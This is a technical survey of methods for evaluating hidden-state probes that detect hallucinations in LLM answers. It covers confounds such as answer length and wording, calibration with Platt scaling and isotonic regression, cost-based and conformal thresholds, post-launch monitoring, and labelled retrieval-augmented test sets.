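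*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports this control for probes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Text alone gave AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B. The probes' AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma. When the gap is small, the test set can't show whether a probe relies on wording or on the property of interest, because hidden states may contain both.

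A test set with misleading cues can show whether a probe relies on shortcuts such as length or wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deceptive wording. The probe was right on the targeted property 79% of the time, while two text-based classifiers were right about 62% of the time. A hallucination test could similarly include short false answers and long correct ones.

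These controls matter for the highest AUROCs in the literature. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports 0.997 to 0.998 for linear probes on HaluEval's questions, using three models compressed to 4-bit weights. The benchmark supplied a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, so the models wrote none of the answers themselves. Each model read the question and a background passage, then one of the two answers, and the probe used the hidden state at the last token.

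The paper includes no length or text-only baseline. The character counts from *Chainpoll* suggest that length alone would reach an AUROC above 0.9 on this benchmark, so the probe's 0.998 is weak evidence that it detects falsehood. The last token may also be a shortcut, since a 66-character answer is probably a sentence ending in a full stop, while a 14-character one is probably a bare name. Probing layer 0 would be a simple check, because the last token's vector there depends only on which token it is. The researcher trained probes on that layer too, but the results table gives only the best layer for each model and dataset.

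The probes scored 0.998 to 1.000 on a second set of simple statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The researcher built its 200 true statements from 78 facts, so some facts must repeat. The researcher did not account for this when splitting the data, so many of the test facts could also have appeared in training. Scores were lower on TruthfulQA (0.90 to 0.92) and on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia (0.92 to 0.96), but these tests also lack a text baseline.

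Sampling-based methods stayed between 0.43 and 0.54 in the same study. This was almost inevitable, because they sample new answers from the question and ignore the supplied one, so the correct and the hallucinated answer to a question get nearly the same score. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, and its results don't show that probes would beat sampling on answers the model wrote itself.

### Twenty-two detectors and a text baseline

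In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much of the reported progress comes from such artefacts. They ran 22 detectors on six test sets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their text baseline, TxtEmb, is the similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. They treat a detector's score as a possible artefact if it is within 0.05 of TxtEmb's.

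The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Here, SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. In the first four sets, the benchmark supplies both a correct and a hallucinated answer.

| Test set | TxtEmb | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
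| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Text alone was nearly enough to detect hallucinations on HaluEval, and it also did well on the legal questions. The most convincing result is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when it was rerun with answers the model generated freely. Natural errors may be harder to detect for other reasons too, but the 0.96 clearly doesn't predict how the probe would perform in use.

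The two supervised probes still did well on HaluBench, averaging 0.88 each over the 12 models, and less well on TruthfulQA, where SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67. The researchers conclude that supervised probes on upper layers detect a real signal and that most other detectors don't.

This conclusion needs some caution. As printed, the formula for TxtEmb compares the two answers with each other, so it gives both the same score. It also needs the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. A trained text-only classifier would better measure what a probe could learn from wording. The paper gives two scores for TxtEmb on HaluBench, about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the results table, so wording may explain part of the probes' 0.91. The paper also doesn't report the AUROC within each of HaluBench's several domains.

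Two results conflict with other studies. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while a very similar probe scored 0.998 in the study of quantized models. The two papers describe different input formats, which may explain the gap, but nobody has tested this. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their table also contains a 0.78 and a 0.39, and they call the benchmark unsolved. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on it with 15,090 training answers instead of 400, so the benchmark itself does not prevent higher scores.

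### Output confidence

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so its confidence is a readily available baseline. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared this baseline with linear probes on 500 TriviaQA questions. They labelled answers by exact match with the reference and measured confidence as the product of the token probabilities, normalised for length.

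| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence scored higher than the probe for every model with at least 410M parameters. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the results table gives 0.101. With 500 questions, gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 are within sampling error, so only the two largest models provide clear evidence. The researchers gave the probe an advantage by reporting its best layer and token position, but it was also at a disadvantage because it read only one of the first five positions, while confidence used the whole answer.

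Obeso and colleagues found the opposite on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, where their linear probe performed much better than perplexity. On short trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's uncertainty performed slightly better than the probe. Answer length is a plausible reason. A low probability in a one-word answer usually means the model is unsure of the fact, whereas many tokens in a paragraph have low probabilities only because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

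Model size alone is a less likely explanation, since the probes Roy and colleagues tested fell further behind at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Training data may matter more, because their probes learned from about 400 answers at a time, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000. The labels also differ. Exact match rejects a correct answer that adds a few words, which can raise or lower a detector's measured performance if its score also depends on wordiness.

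The gap between 0.91 and 0.56 on HaluBench may have another cause. The labels come with the benchmark, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably given answers written by other models. In that case, the log-probability measures how likely Llama was to produce another model's wording, rather than how confident it was in its own answer.

Roy and colleagues argue that a probe's real advantage is that it works before the model writes anything. The AUROC at that point was between 0.60 and 0.66 for the four largest models. Because the probe has only the question to work with, the right baseline is a classifier based on the question's text, which the paper doesn't include. They also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting hidden states along the probe's direction. This failed in all 42 combinations of model and shift strength, so the direction may only correlate with hallucination, as a difficult topic does.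 But they shifted only one layer and position at a time, and a broader intervention might have had an effect.

### Asking the model, shuffling labels and changing datasets

A probe should also outperform prompting the same model for a verdict. When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted their observer models directly, the smallest Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.661 and the largest 0.728. Probes on the same two models scored 0.879 and 0.894. Both approaches take one forward pass, so a probe that only matched prompting would have no speed advantage. They used a single prompt, and a fairer test would try several on validation data.

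Shuffling the test labels checks the evaluation but can't show whether a detector relies on a shortcut. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels 30 times without retraining and got average AUROCs close to 0.50. Any fixed set of scores would give that result. One of their detectors passed the test with 0.500, even though they dismissed its AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval as an artefact.

A more useful control is to shuffle the labels before splitting the data, keeping each question's labels together, and then rerun the whole procedure, including training and the choice of layer. If the AUROC still averages well above 0.5, the probe has seen the test questions in training or the evaluator has chosen the layer on the test set. This control can't detect a length shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and label.

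A dataset not used in training can reveal a shortcut that exists in only one benchmark. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluBench, the AUROC was 0.307. A score that far below 0.5 can occur if hallucinated answers are longer in one dataset and shorter in the other. (The same table gives DRIFT only 0.804 when it is trained and tested on HaluBench, well below the 0.91 reported elsewhere, so these figures are rough.)

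A probe's good performance on a second dataset is weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on a shortcut if both datasets share that shortcut. For example, longer answers are more often hallucinated in the question-answering parts of both RAGTruth and HaluEval, so a probe that transfers between them still needs to be compared with a length baseline on the second dataset.

### A minimum set of controls

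| Control | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | AUROC of the word count, and the probe's AUROC within length deciles, for each task | The probe falls towards 0.5 within deciles |
| Text-only classifier | TF-IDF and logistic regression on the probe's training split, once with only the answers and once with only the questions | Its AUROC is close to the probe's |
| Output confidence | Average log-probability of the generator's own tokens | It matches or beats the probe |
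| The model asked directly | Probability of "Yes", with the prompt chosen on validation data | It matches or beats the probe |
| Shuffled labels | Labels shuffled by question before the split, then the full procedure repeated | The average AUROC is clearly above 0.5 |
| A dataset not used in training | The trained probe, unchanged, with a length baseline on the new data | The probe scores near or below 0.5, or no better than length |

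The first four controls should use the same test answers as the probe, so that a paired bootstrap can give a confidence interval for each difference in AUROC. If the judge might rely on the same shortcut as the probe, the evaluator can repeat these controls on the human-labelled audit sample. Output confidence is unavailable when the generator's provider doesn't share token probabilities. Log-probabilities from an observer model are an easy substitute to compute, but they measure how predictable the text is to that model rather than the generator's confidence.

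## Turning scores into probabilities and a threshold

An operator who wants to put warnings on answers needs a cut-off score, which AUROC doesn't provide. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the operator can set the cut-off by deciding how bad a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm. Raw probe scores are rarely calibrated. A few hundred labelled answers can correct much of the error, but the correction depends on who labelled them and on how common hallucinations are.

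### Measuring calibration

Suppose a probe scores 200 answers that were not in its training set, and people label all of them. The table sorts the answers into four bins by score.

| Score | Answers | Hallucinated | Average score | Share hallucinated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 80 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
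| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's hallucination rate against its average score. The points of a calibrated probe lie close to the diagonal. Here all four points lie below it, so the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = (80 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.125.

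A probe can have a low ECE and still be useless. In this sample, 54 of the 200 answers are hallucinated, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.27 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish hallucinated answers from supported ones. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a supported one, and lower is better. If we treat every answer as having its bin's average score, the probe's Brier score is 0.152, compared with 0.197 for the constant 0.27. Replacing each score with its bin's share of hallucinated answers would lower the probe's Brier score to 0.131.

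ECE and Brier score can favour different detectors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two hidden-state probes with four confidence signals from a model's outputs. After recalibration, the output signals had ECEs of 0.016 to 0.037, and the linear probe had the highest ECE, 0.072. Yet it also had the best Brier score, probably because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

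A detector can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the method with the second-highest AUROC had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of the answers with those scores were hallucinated. The best-calibrated method, with an ECE of 0.083, ranked fourth of six by AUROC.

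Small test sets also inflate the ECE, because the share of hallucinated answers in each bin varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated probe tested on 100 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an average ECE of about 0.10. With 2,700 answers, it would be about 0.02. Papers that report an ECE should therefore also report the number of answers and bins.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another type of classifier, fits a new sigmoid to the probe's output:

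p = sigmoid(A × z + B),

where z is the probe's raw total, w·h + b, before its own sigmoid. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled answers that played no part in training the probe.
2. Compute z for each of them.
3. Find the A and B that minimise the logistic-regression penalty on these answers.
4. Pass every new answer's z through the fitted sigmoid.

A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them up or down. In the example above, A is close to 1 and B is −0.86, so scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.04, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.79. If A is positive, the AUROC stays the same.

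Step 1 matters because probes are overconfident on their training answers. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted a full-width probe that had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but 0.801 on the test set. A sigmoid fitted to the training scores would give probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if the probe were almost always right.

Platt also softened the labels to limit overfitting. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, the targets become (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2) instead of 1 and 0. Here they would be 55/56 and 1/148, which barely changes the fit. With only three positives, the target for positives would be 0.8.

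Software sometimes fits the sigmoid to the probe's score instead of z, which can make calibration worse. If the scores are already calibrated, A = 1 and B = 0 leave them unchanged when the input is z, but no values of A and B do when the input is the score. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling on the scores also can't properly calibrate a model trained after discarding part of the larger class, even if the model is perfect for the reduced data. A logistic model trained this way needs only a change to the intercept, B.

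### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of hallucination never falls as the score rises. It replaces the sigmoid with a step function, which an algorithm called pair-adjacent violators builds as follows:

1. Sort the held-out answers by score, lowest first, and give each its label, 0 or 1, as a starting value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
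3. Repeat, merging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

The seven answers used earlier have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The label falls from 1 to 0 between 0.7 and 0.8, so those two answers merge into a group with an average label of 0.5. The answer at 0.4 has a label of 1, which is higher than 0.5, so it joins the group and raises the average to 0.67. The final function is 0 up to a score of 0.3, 0.67 from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 at 0.9.

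This example also shows how isotonic regression overfits, since it assigns a probability of exactly 1 based on one answer. Merging creates ties, which raise the AUROC on these seven answers from 10/12 to 11/12 even though the probe hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore compute the AUROC from the original scores.

### How many labels each method needs

*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on boosted decision trees for eight classification problems, with calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Calibration reduced the squared error even with very small sets. Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases because isotonic regression overfits more easily.

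Results on a medical probe are similar. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* calibrated with about 100 answers for each combination of four models and four writing styles. The average ECE was 0.341 for raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. The researchers suspect that isotonic regression overfit, but on textbook-style answers it did almost as well as Platt scaling (0.094 and 0.086), so the sample size may not fully explain the difference. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05, which the researchers note is the usual standard for good calibration. With about 100 test answers in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would often miss that standard.

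Platt scaling isn't always better with few labels. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) points out that it needs less data only if a sigmoid fits the true relationship between score and probability, and is biased otherwise. In *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), isotonic regression worked better with only tens of labels and very rare positives, though the goal was to estimate a classifier's performance.

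For a linear probe, Platt scaling on a few hundred labels is a reasonable start. With the 200 answers in the example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.39, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.48. With more than 2,000 labels, an evaluator can fit both methods and keep the one with the lower Brier score on answers not used for fitting.

### Fitting to the judge's labels

A probe calibrated on a judge's labels gives the probability that the judge would assign the label "hallucinated". The ECE computed on those labels measures only how well the probe's scores match the judge's verdicts.

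Write TPR for the judge's sensitivity and FPR for its false-positive rate. If both are constant, solving the earlier formula for the judge's chance of flagging an answer gives

true p = (judged p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Obeso and colleagues audited entity labels and found a TPR of 0.806 and an FPR of 0.158. Correcting for those rates turns a judged probability of 0.5 into (0.5 − 0.158) / 0.648, or 0.53, but it turns 0.9 into 1.15, which is impossible. A judge with these rates would flag 80.6% of entities that are certain to be hallucinated and 15.8% of those certain to be correct, so judged probabilities should fall between 0.158 and 0.806.

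A value outside that range means the error rates aren't constant, the audit mismeasured them, or the calibration curve is wrong. Menon and colleagues warn that a logistic model can produce values close to 1 however noisy the labels are. To check the curve, the evaluator can look at held-out answers with judged probabilities near 0.9. If the judge flags only 80% of them, the curve is wrong. If it flags 90%, the assumed error rates don't apply to those answers.

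Part of the problem is the TPR, which was 100% on the entities the judge listed. With that TPR, the correction changes 0.9 to 0.88, but it changes 0.5 to 0.41 instead of 0.53. The correction's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the audited items match the ones being scored.

An operator who needs only a cut-off doesn't have to convert every score. Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off on the true probability corresponds exactly to one on the judged probability, which here is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true cut-off. At the original rates, a true cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.48, so ignoring the judge's errors would do little harm. But a true cut-off of 0.1 becomes 0.22, and an operator who applied 0.1 to the judged probabilities would flag everything, because none should be below 0.158.

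*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the labeller's known error rates to estimate the true accuracy in each bin from the noisy labels, then chooses the temperature that minimises the corrected calibration error. The temperature is a number T that divides the raw total, so the method is Platt scaling with A = 1/T and B = 0. For a yes-or-no probe, it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct scores that are all too high.

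Using human labels avoids having to assume constant error rates. The 300 labels from the worked audit are enough for a Platt fit, with the same weights as before.

### When hallucinations become rarer

Measured against the judge's labels, the LoRA probe by Obeso and colleagues catches 72% of hallucinated entities in long answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 items at three levels of prevalence.

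| Prevalence | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 252 | 98 | 65 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 72 | 28 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 36 | 14 | 95 | 0.27 |

At 5%, nearly three in four warnings are false.

A probability fitted at one prevalence is also wrong at another. The correction uses odds, which are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)].

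A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. Lowering the prevalence from 35% to 10% multiplies the odds by 0.111 / 0.538 = 0.21, so the probability becomes 0.21 / 1.21, or 0.17. In Platt scaling, this is the same as adding log 0.21, about −1.6, to B.

The correction assumes that the score distributions for hallucinated and supported answers each stay the same. This is plausible if the same generator starts receiving easier questions, but doubtful if a better generator replaces it, because the remaining errors may be subtler and get lower scores. The operator also has to know the new prevalence, which usually requires some new human labels.

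Without a correction, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had an ECE of 0.073 to 0.088 on all 2,700 test answers, 34.9% of which contained hallucinations, and up to 0.121 within a single task. With a cut-off of 0.5, the best probe's F1 was 0.763 on the whole set but 0.404 to 0.405 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in 9.3% and 10.2% of cases.

Much of that fall would occur even if the probe worked equally well on every generator. If a probe caught 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, its F1 would be 0.76 at a prevalence of 34.9% and 0.49 at 10%. The remaining gap is consistent with the probe's weaker ranking of answers from those two generators.

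The training method also affects what a score of 0.5 means. Rathmayr and colleagues used balanced class weights, which give hallucinated and supported answers equal influence in training, so the probe scores answers as if half of them were hallucinated. The old prevalence in the formula is therefore 50%, whatever the actual rate in the training set. If the probe is otherwise calibrated, a score of 0.5 means a 35% chance of hallucination on the whole test set and a 10% chance for a generator that hallucinates in 10% of answers.

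This may be why 0.5 was nearly the best cut-off on the whole set. With calibrated probabilities, F1 is highest when the cut-off is half of the best achievable F1. That would be about 0.38 here, close to the probability of 0.35 that corresponds to a score of 0.5. On GPT-4's answers, the same cut-off is probably too low and flags too many supported answers.

Averaging the probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported spans of text reduced the ECE to 0.037. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 rose to between 0.563 and 0.579 on outputs from the two GPT generators, still far below the combined detector's 0.820 on the whole set. F1 was also sensitive to small changes in the averaging weights. Giving the span detector a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.45 changed the AUROC by 0.0004 but lowered F1 from 0.820 to 0.804.

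### One curve or several

A single Platt fit applies the same correction to every kind of answer. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting a separate curve for each cluster of similar samples. A RAG operator could fit one curve per task, but each curve would need its own labels. A compromise is to share A across tasks and fit only B for each one, since differences in prevalence affect only B.

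The medical probe's best cut-off varied widely with the type of text. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that maximised sensitivity plus specificity was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' wording, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. Despite this spread, keeping the cut-off at 0.5 lowered accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points. Those figures overestimate the loss, because the researchers chose the best cut-offs using the test answers.

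### Choosing a cut-off from costs

Let M be the cost of missing a hallucination and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving an answer unflagged costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed hallucination is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. In the 200-answer example, the recalibrated scores are 0.04, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.79, so the rule flags every answer outside the lowest bin. Adding up the weighted errors directly gives the same result.

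| Raw scores flagged | False alarms | Missed hallucinations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| 0.25 and above | 70 | 4 | 106 |
| 0.5 and above | 30 | 14 | 156 |
| 0.75 and above | 6 | 30 | 276 |
| None | 0 | 54 | 486 |

The default cut-off of 0.5 on the raw scores leads to a greater loss than flagging every answer. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule gives a cut-off of 0.5 on the recalibrated scores, so only the top bin gets a warning.

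An operator can choose a threshold by adding up the weighted errors on labelled answers, even with uncalibrated scores, but has to repeat this whenever the weights for false alarms and misses or the prevalence of hallucinations change. With calibrated probabilities, the operator can calculate a new threshold directly from the new weights. If staff time is the limit, calibration is unnecessary, because a team that can review 50 answers a day can take the 50 with the highest scores.

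As with the choice of layer, the operator should choose the cut-off on one set of answers and report its precision and recall on another.

### Conformal cut-offs

Some operators have a target such as "catch 90% of hallucinations" instead of a pair of costs. Conformal methods choose a cut-off that meets such a target on average, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The method in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses only hallucinated answers. It sorts their n scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1) × α as the cut-off, where α is the share of hallucinations the operator is willing to miss. It then flags every new answer that scores at or above the cut-off.

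The position is rarely a whole number. The paper rounds it up, but a strict guarantee requires rounding down. With 50 hallucinated answers and α = 0.10, for example, the position is 5.1. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it scores below the fifth-lowest score with probability 5/51 (9.8%) and below the sixth-lowest with probability 6/51 (11.8%), which exceeds α.

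The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over possible calibration samples. With 50 hallucinated answers in the sample, the miss rate of any one cut-off could easily fall between 3% and 19%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a useless probe can meet the target by flagging 90% of all answers.

Calibrating on supported answers limits false alarms instead. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) compares a new answer's scores with the scores of answers known not to be hallucinated. For each score, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of those answers that scored at least as high. It then combines the p-values from several detectors into one decision with a bounded false-alarm rate.

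Both guarantees hold when only prevalence changes, because each uses answers from only one class, but they break when the kind of hallucination changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also sets a target for recall and adapts the cut-off when the mix of subpopulations differs from that in the calibration data.

These guarantees apply to whatever the labels measure. If a judge picked the hallucinated answers, the guarantees cover answers that the judge would flag, but not hallucinations that the judge misses. Hallucinated answers from the worked audit would also need to keep their weights when used in this recipe.

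### Monitoring after launch

The share of answers the probe flags is easy to track because it requires no labels. With 72% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the probe would flag about 32% of answers if 35% were hallucinated, and about 16% if 10% were. A sudden change in the share could come from a change in the generator's hallucination rate or from drift in the scores, and the share alone can't distinguish the two. Tracking it separately for each generator and task makes the cause easier to find.

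Software changes can also change the scores. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their observer at a different numeric precision from the one used in training and saw AUROC fall by 0.02 to 0.16. Operators should therefore keep the observer's version, precision and input template fixed, and rescore a stored set of answers after every update to detect score changes caused by the software.

Only fresh human labels can show whether the probabilities are still right. Each month, the operator can have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers, then redraw the reliability diagram, weighting the answers to correct for how they were sampled. If 79 of 100 flagged answers were hallucinated, that would put precision between 70% and 86%, which is enough to notice a fall to 44% but not one to 75%. If all the points have moved to the same side of the diagonal, refitting B may be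 enough. If the AUROC has fallen too, recalibration won't help, and the probe needs new training data.

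## Building a test set of retrieval-augmented answers

To label a retrieval-augmented answer for faithfulness, a person needs the question, the answer and the passages that were in the generator's prompt. The same sentence can be faithful or hallucinated depending on which passages the search component fetched. Each item in the test set therefore includes the passages, question and answer, so that people can check its label later.

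### One question, eight cases

The table shows how to label several answers to a question about when the Eiffel Tower was finished (1889), depending on what the passages contain. For faithfulness, the passages replace the reference in the earlier formula y_faith.

| Date in the passages | Answer | Hallucinated under faithfulness? | Hallucinated under factual correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | "1889" | No | No |
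| None | "1889" | Yes | No |
| 1899 (an error) | "1899" | No | Yes |
| 1889 | "1899" | Yes | Yes |
| 1899 (an error) | "1889" | Yes | No |
| None | "1899" | Yes | Yes |
| None | "The passages give no date" | Refusal | Refusal |
| 1889 | "1889. I based this on the passages." | No | No |

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count a detail as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. An example is the name of a local officer whom the source doesn't name. They argue that models often get such details wrong, and that operators usually tell a model not to add unsupported facts. Their annotators also marked which of these spans may be true. An evaluator can drop the marked spans to bring the labels closer to factual correctness, but an answer that repeats an error from the source will still count as correct.

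Chen and colleagues told the annotators of TRIVIA+ to accept any sentence the article supports, even an obviously wrong one. Generators do write such sentences. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) swapped the names of people and places in the source text for 20 topics, and all six models still used the altered text, though less than the original. A perfect faithfulness probe would give these answers low hallucination scores, so an operator needs some other protection against bad documents.

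Evidence can also be missing because the system cut a passage short. In one example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, the answer is that a water polo team scored on 3 of its 5 extra-player shots, but the passage breaks off after "scoring on 3". The right label is "Not Mentioned", even though the full article may well contain the total number of shots.

If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should decline to give one. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) labels "I don't know" as hallucinated if the passage contains the answer and as not hallucinated if it doesn't. This is partly reasonable, since "the passages contain no date" is false if they do contain one, but it puts failures to answer in the same class as invented facts. A separate refusal label, with a note of whether the passages contained the answer, keeps the two apart.

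The labelling rules also need to cover harmless additions. Chen and colleagues label remarks that don't bear on the question "Supplementary" and count them as faithful. They also accept paraphrases and simple inferences. If the article describes a company that will "pick, pack, ship" products, annotators accept the claim that it handles fulfilment logistics. Annotators may look up general terms on the web, but not specific events, dates or people. An answer that calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar is therefore unfaithful if the article mentions only his name.

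### Sets with human labels

RAGTruth is the largest human-labelled set described here. It has 2,965 inputs: 989 questions with three web passages each, 1,033 business records to turn into prose, and 943 news articles to summarise. Six models from 2023 responded to every input, which gave 17,790 answers. Two people marked the hallucinated spans in each answer, and a third reviewed the answer if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. If each flagged 43% of answers, the same share as in the final labels, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.

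Only the question-answering third resembles a typical retrieval system, and Niu and colleagues made it easier to annotate by keeping only questions about daily life. Hallucinations appear in 29.1% of its responses, compared with 68.6% of those based on business records. Part of the difference arises because the annotators count it as a hallucination when a field such as "outdoor seating" is empty and the model writes that there is none. They also flagged these spans separately, so an evaluator who disagrees with this rule can remove them.

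TRIVIA+, from May 2026, has 3,224 answers. Its contexts have a median length of 2,800 characters, a mean of 9,300 and a maximum of 94,000, whereas no question in RAGTruth has a context longer than about 2,800. Chen and colleagues took the questions from five existing datasets and the answers from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model they leave unnamed for legal reasons.

Labelling was harder than for RAGTruth. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and the researchers added two more, then another two, if there was no clear majority. In the second round, they removed the least accurate annotators and had three people label each answer. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Given the individual accuracy of 77% mentioned earlier and two possible labels, that figure would have been 92% if their errors were independent. The gap suggests that some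 sentences mislead several people at once, and extra votes don't correct those errors. Agreement among three annotators was only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

To find more hallucinations with the same number of annotators, the researchers kept only questions on which an answer scored below 0.1 on ROUGE against the reference. Long correct answers also score low, so the filter probably favours them too. The researchers report that detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between answers scoring below 0.01 and those scoring between 0.01 and 0.1. Both groups passed the filter, so this comparison can't show how detectors would perform on the answers the filter removed.

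The name "Dolly" covers sets with different kinds of labels, so an AUROC on "Dolly" is hard to interpret without knowing which set it came from. Chen and colleagues list two of them, Dolly (AC) and Dolly (NC), as human-labelled. Both come from RefChecker, a 2024 project that checks answers claim by claim. Dolly (NC) has only 100 questions, with web passages and answers from seven models, and 44.5% of its answers are hallucinated. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the closed questions in Dolly-15k. GPT-4 assigned those labels by comparing each answer with a standard answer, so a detail that the passage supports but the standard answer omits could count as a hallucination.

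DelucionQA is a smaller human-labelled option, consisting of questions about car manuals. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it alongside RAGTruth.

### Sets without human labels

Ridder and Schilling built HalluRAG from Wikipedia sentences whose sources date from after 22 February 2024, so that the facts couldn't have been in the generators' training data. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence. Each generator then answered the question twice, once with the right passage in the prompt and once with an unrelated one.

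GPT-4o also labelled each sentence of the answers. It filled in four yes-or-no fields: whether the sentence conflicts with the source, whether the source supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table converts the four values into a label. Some combinations should be impossible, so checking for them is an easy way to catch some of a judge's mistakes. The researchers dropped the 8% of sentences that had such combinations, which left 19,731.

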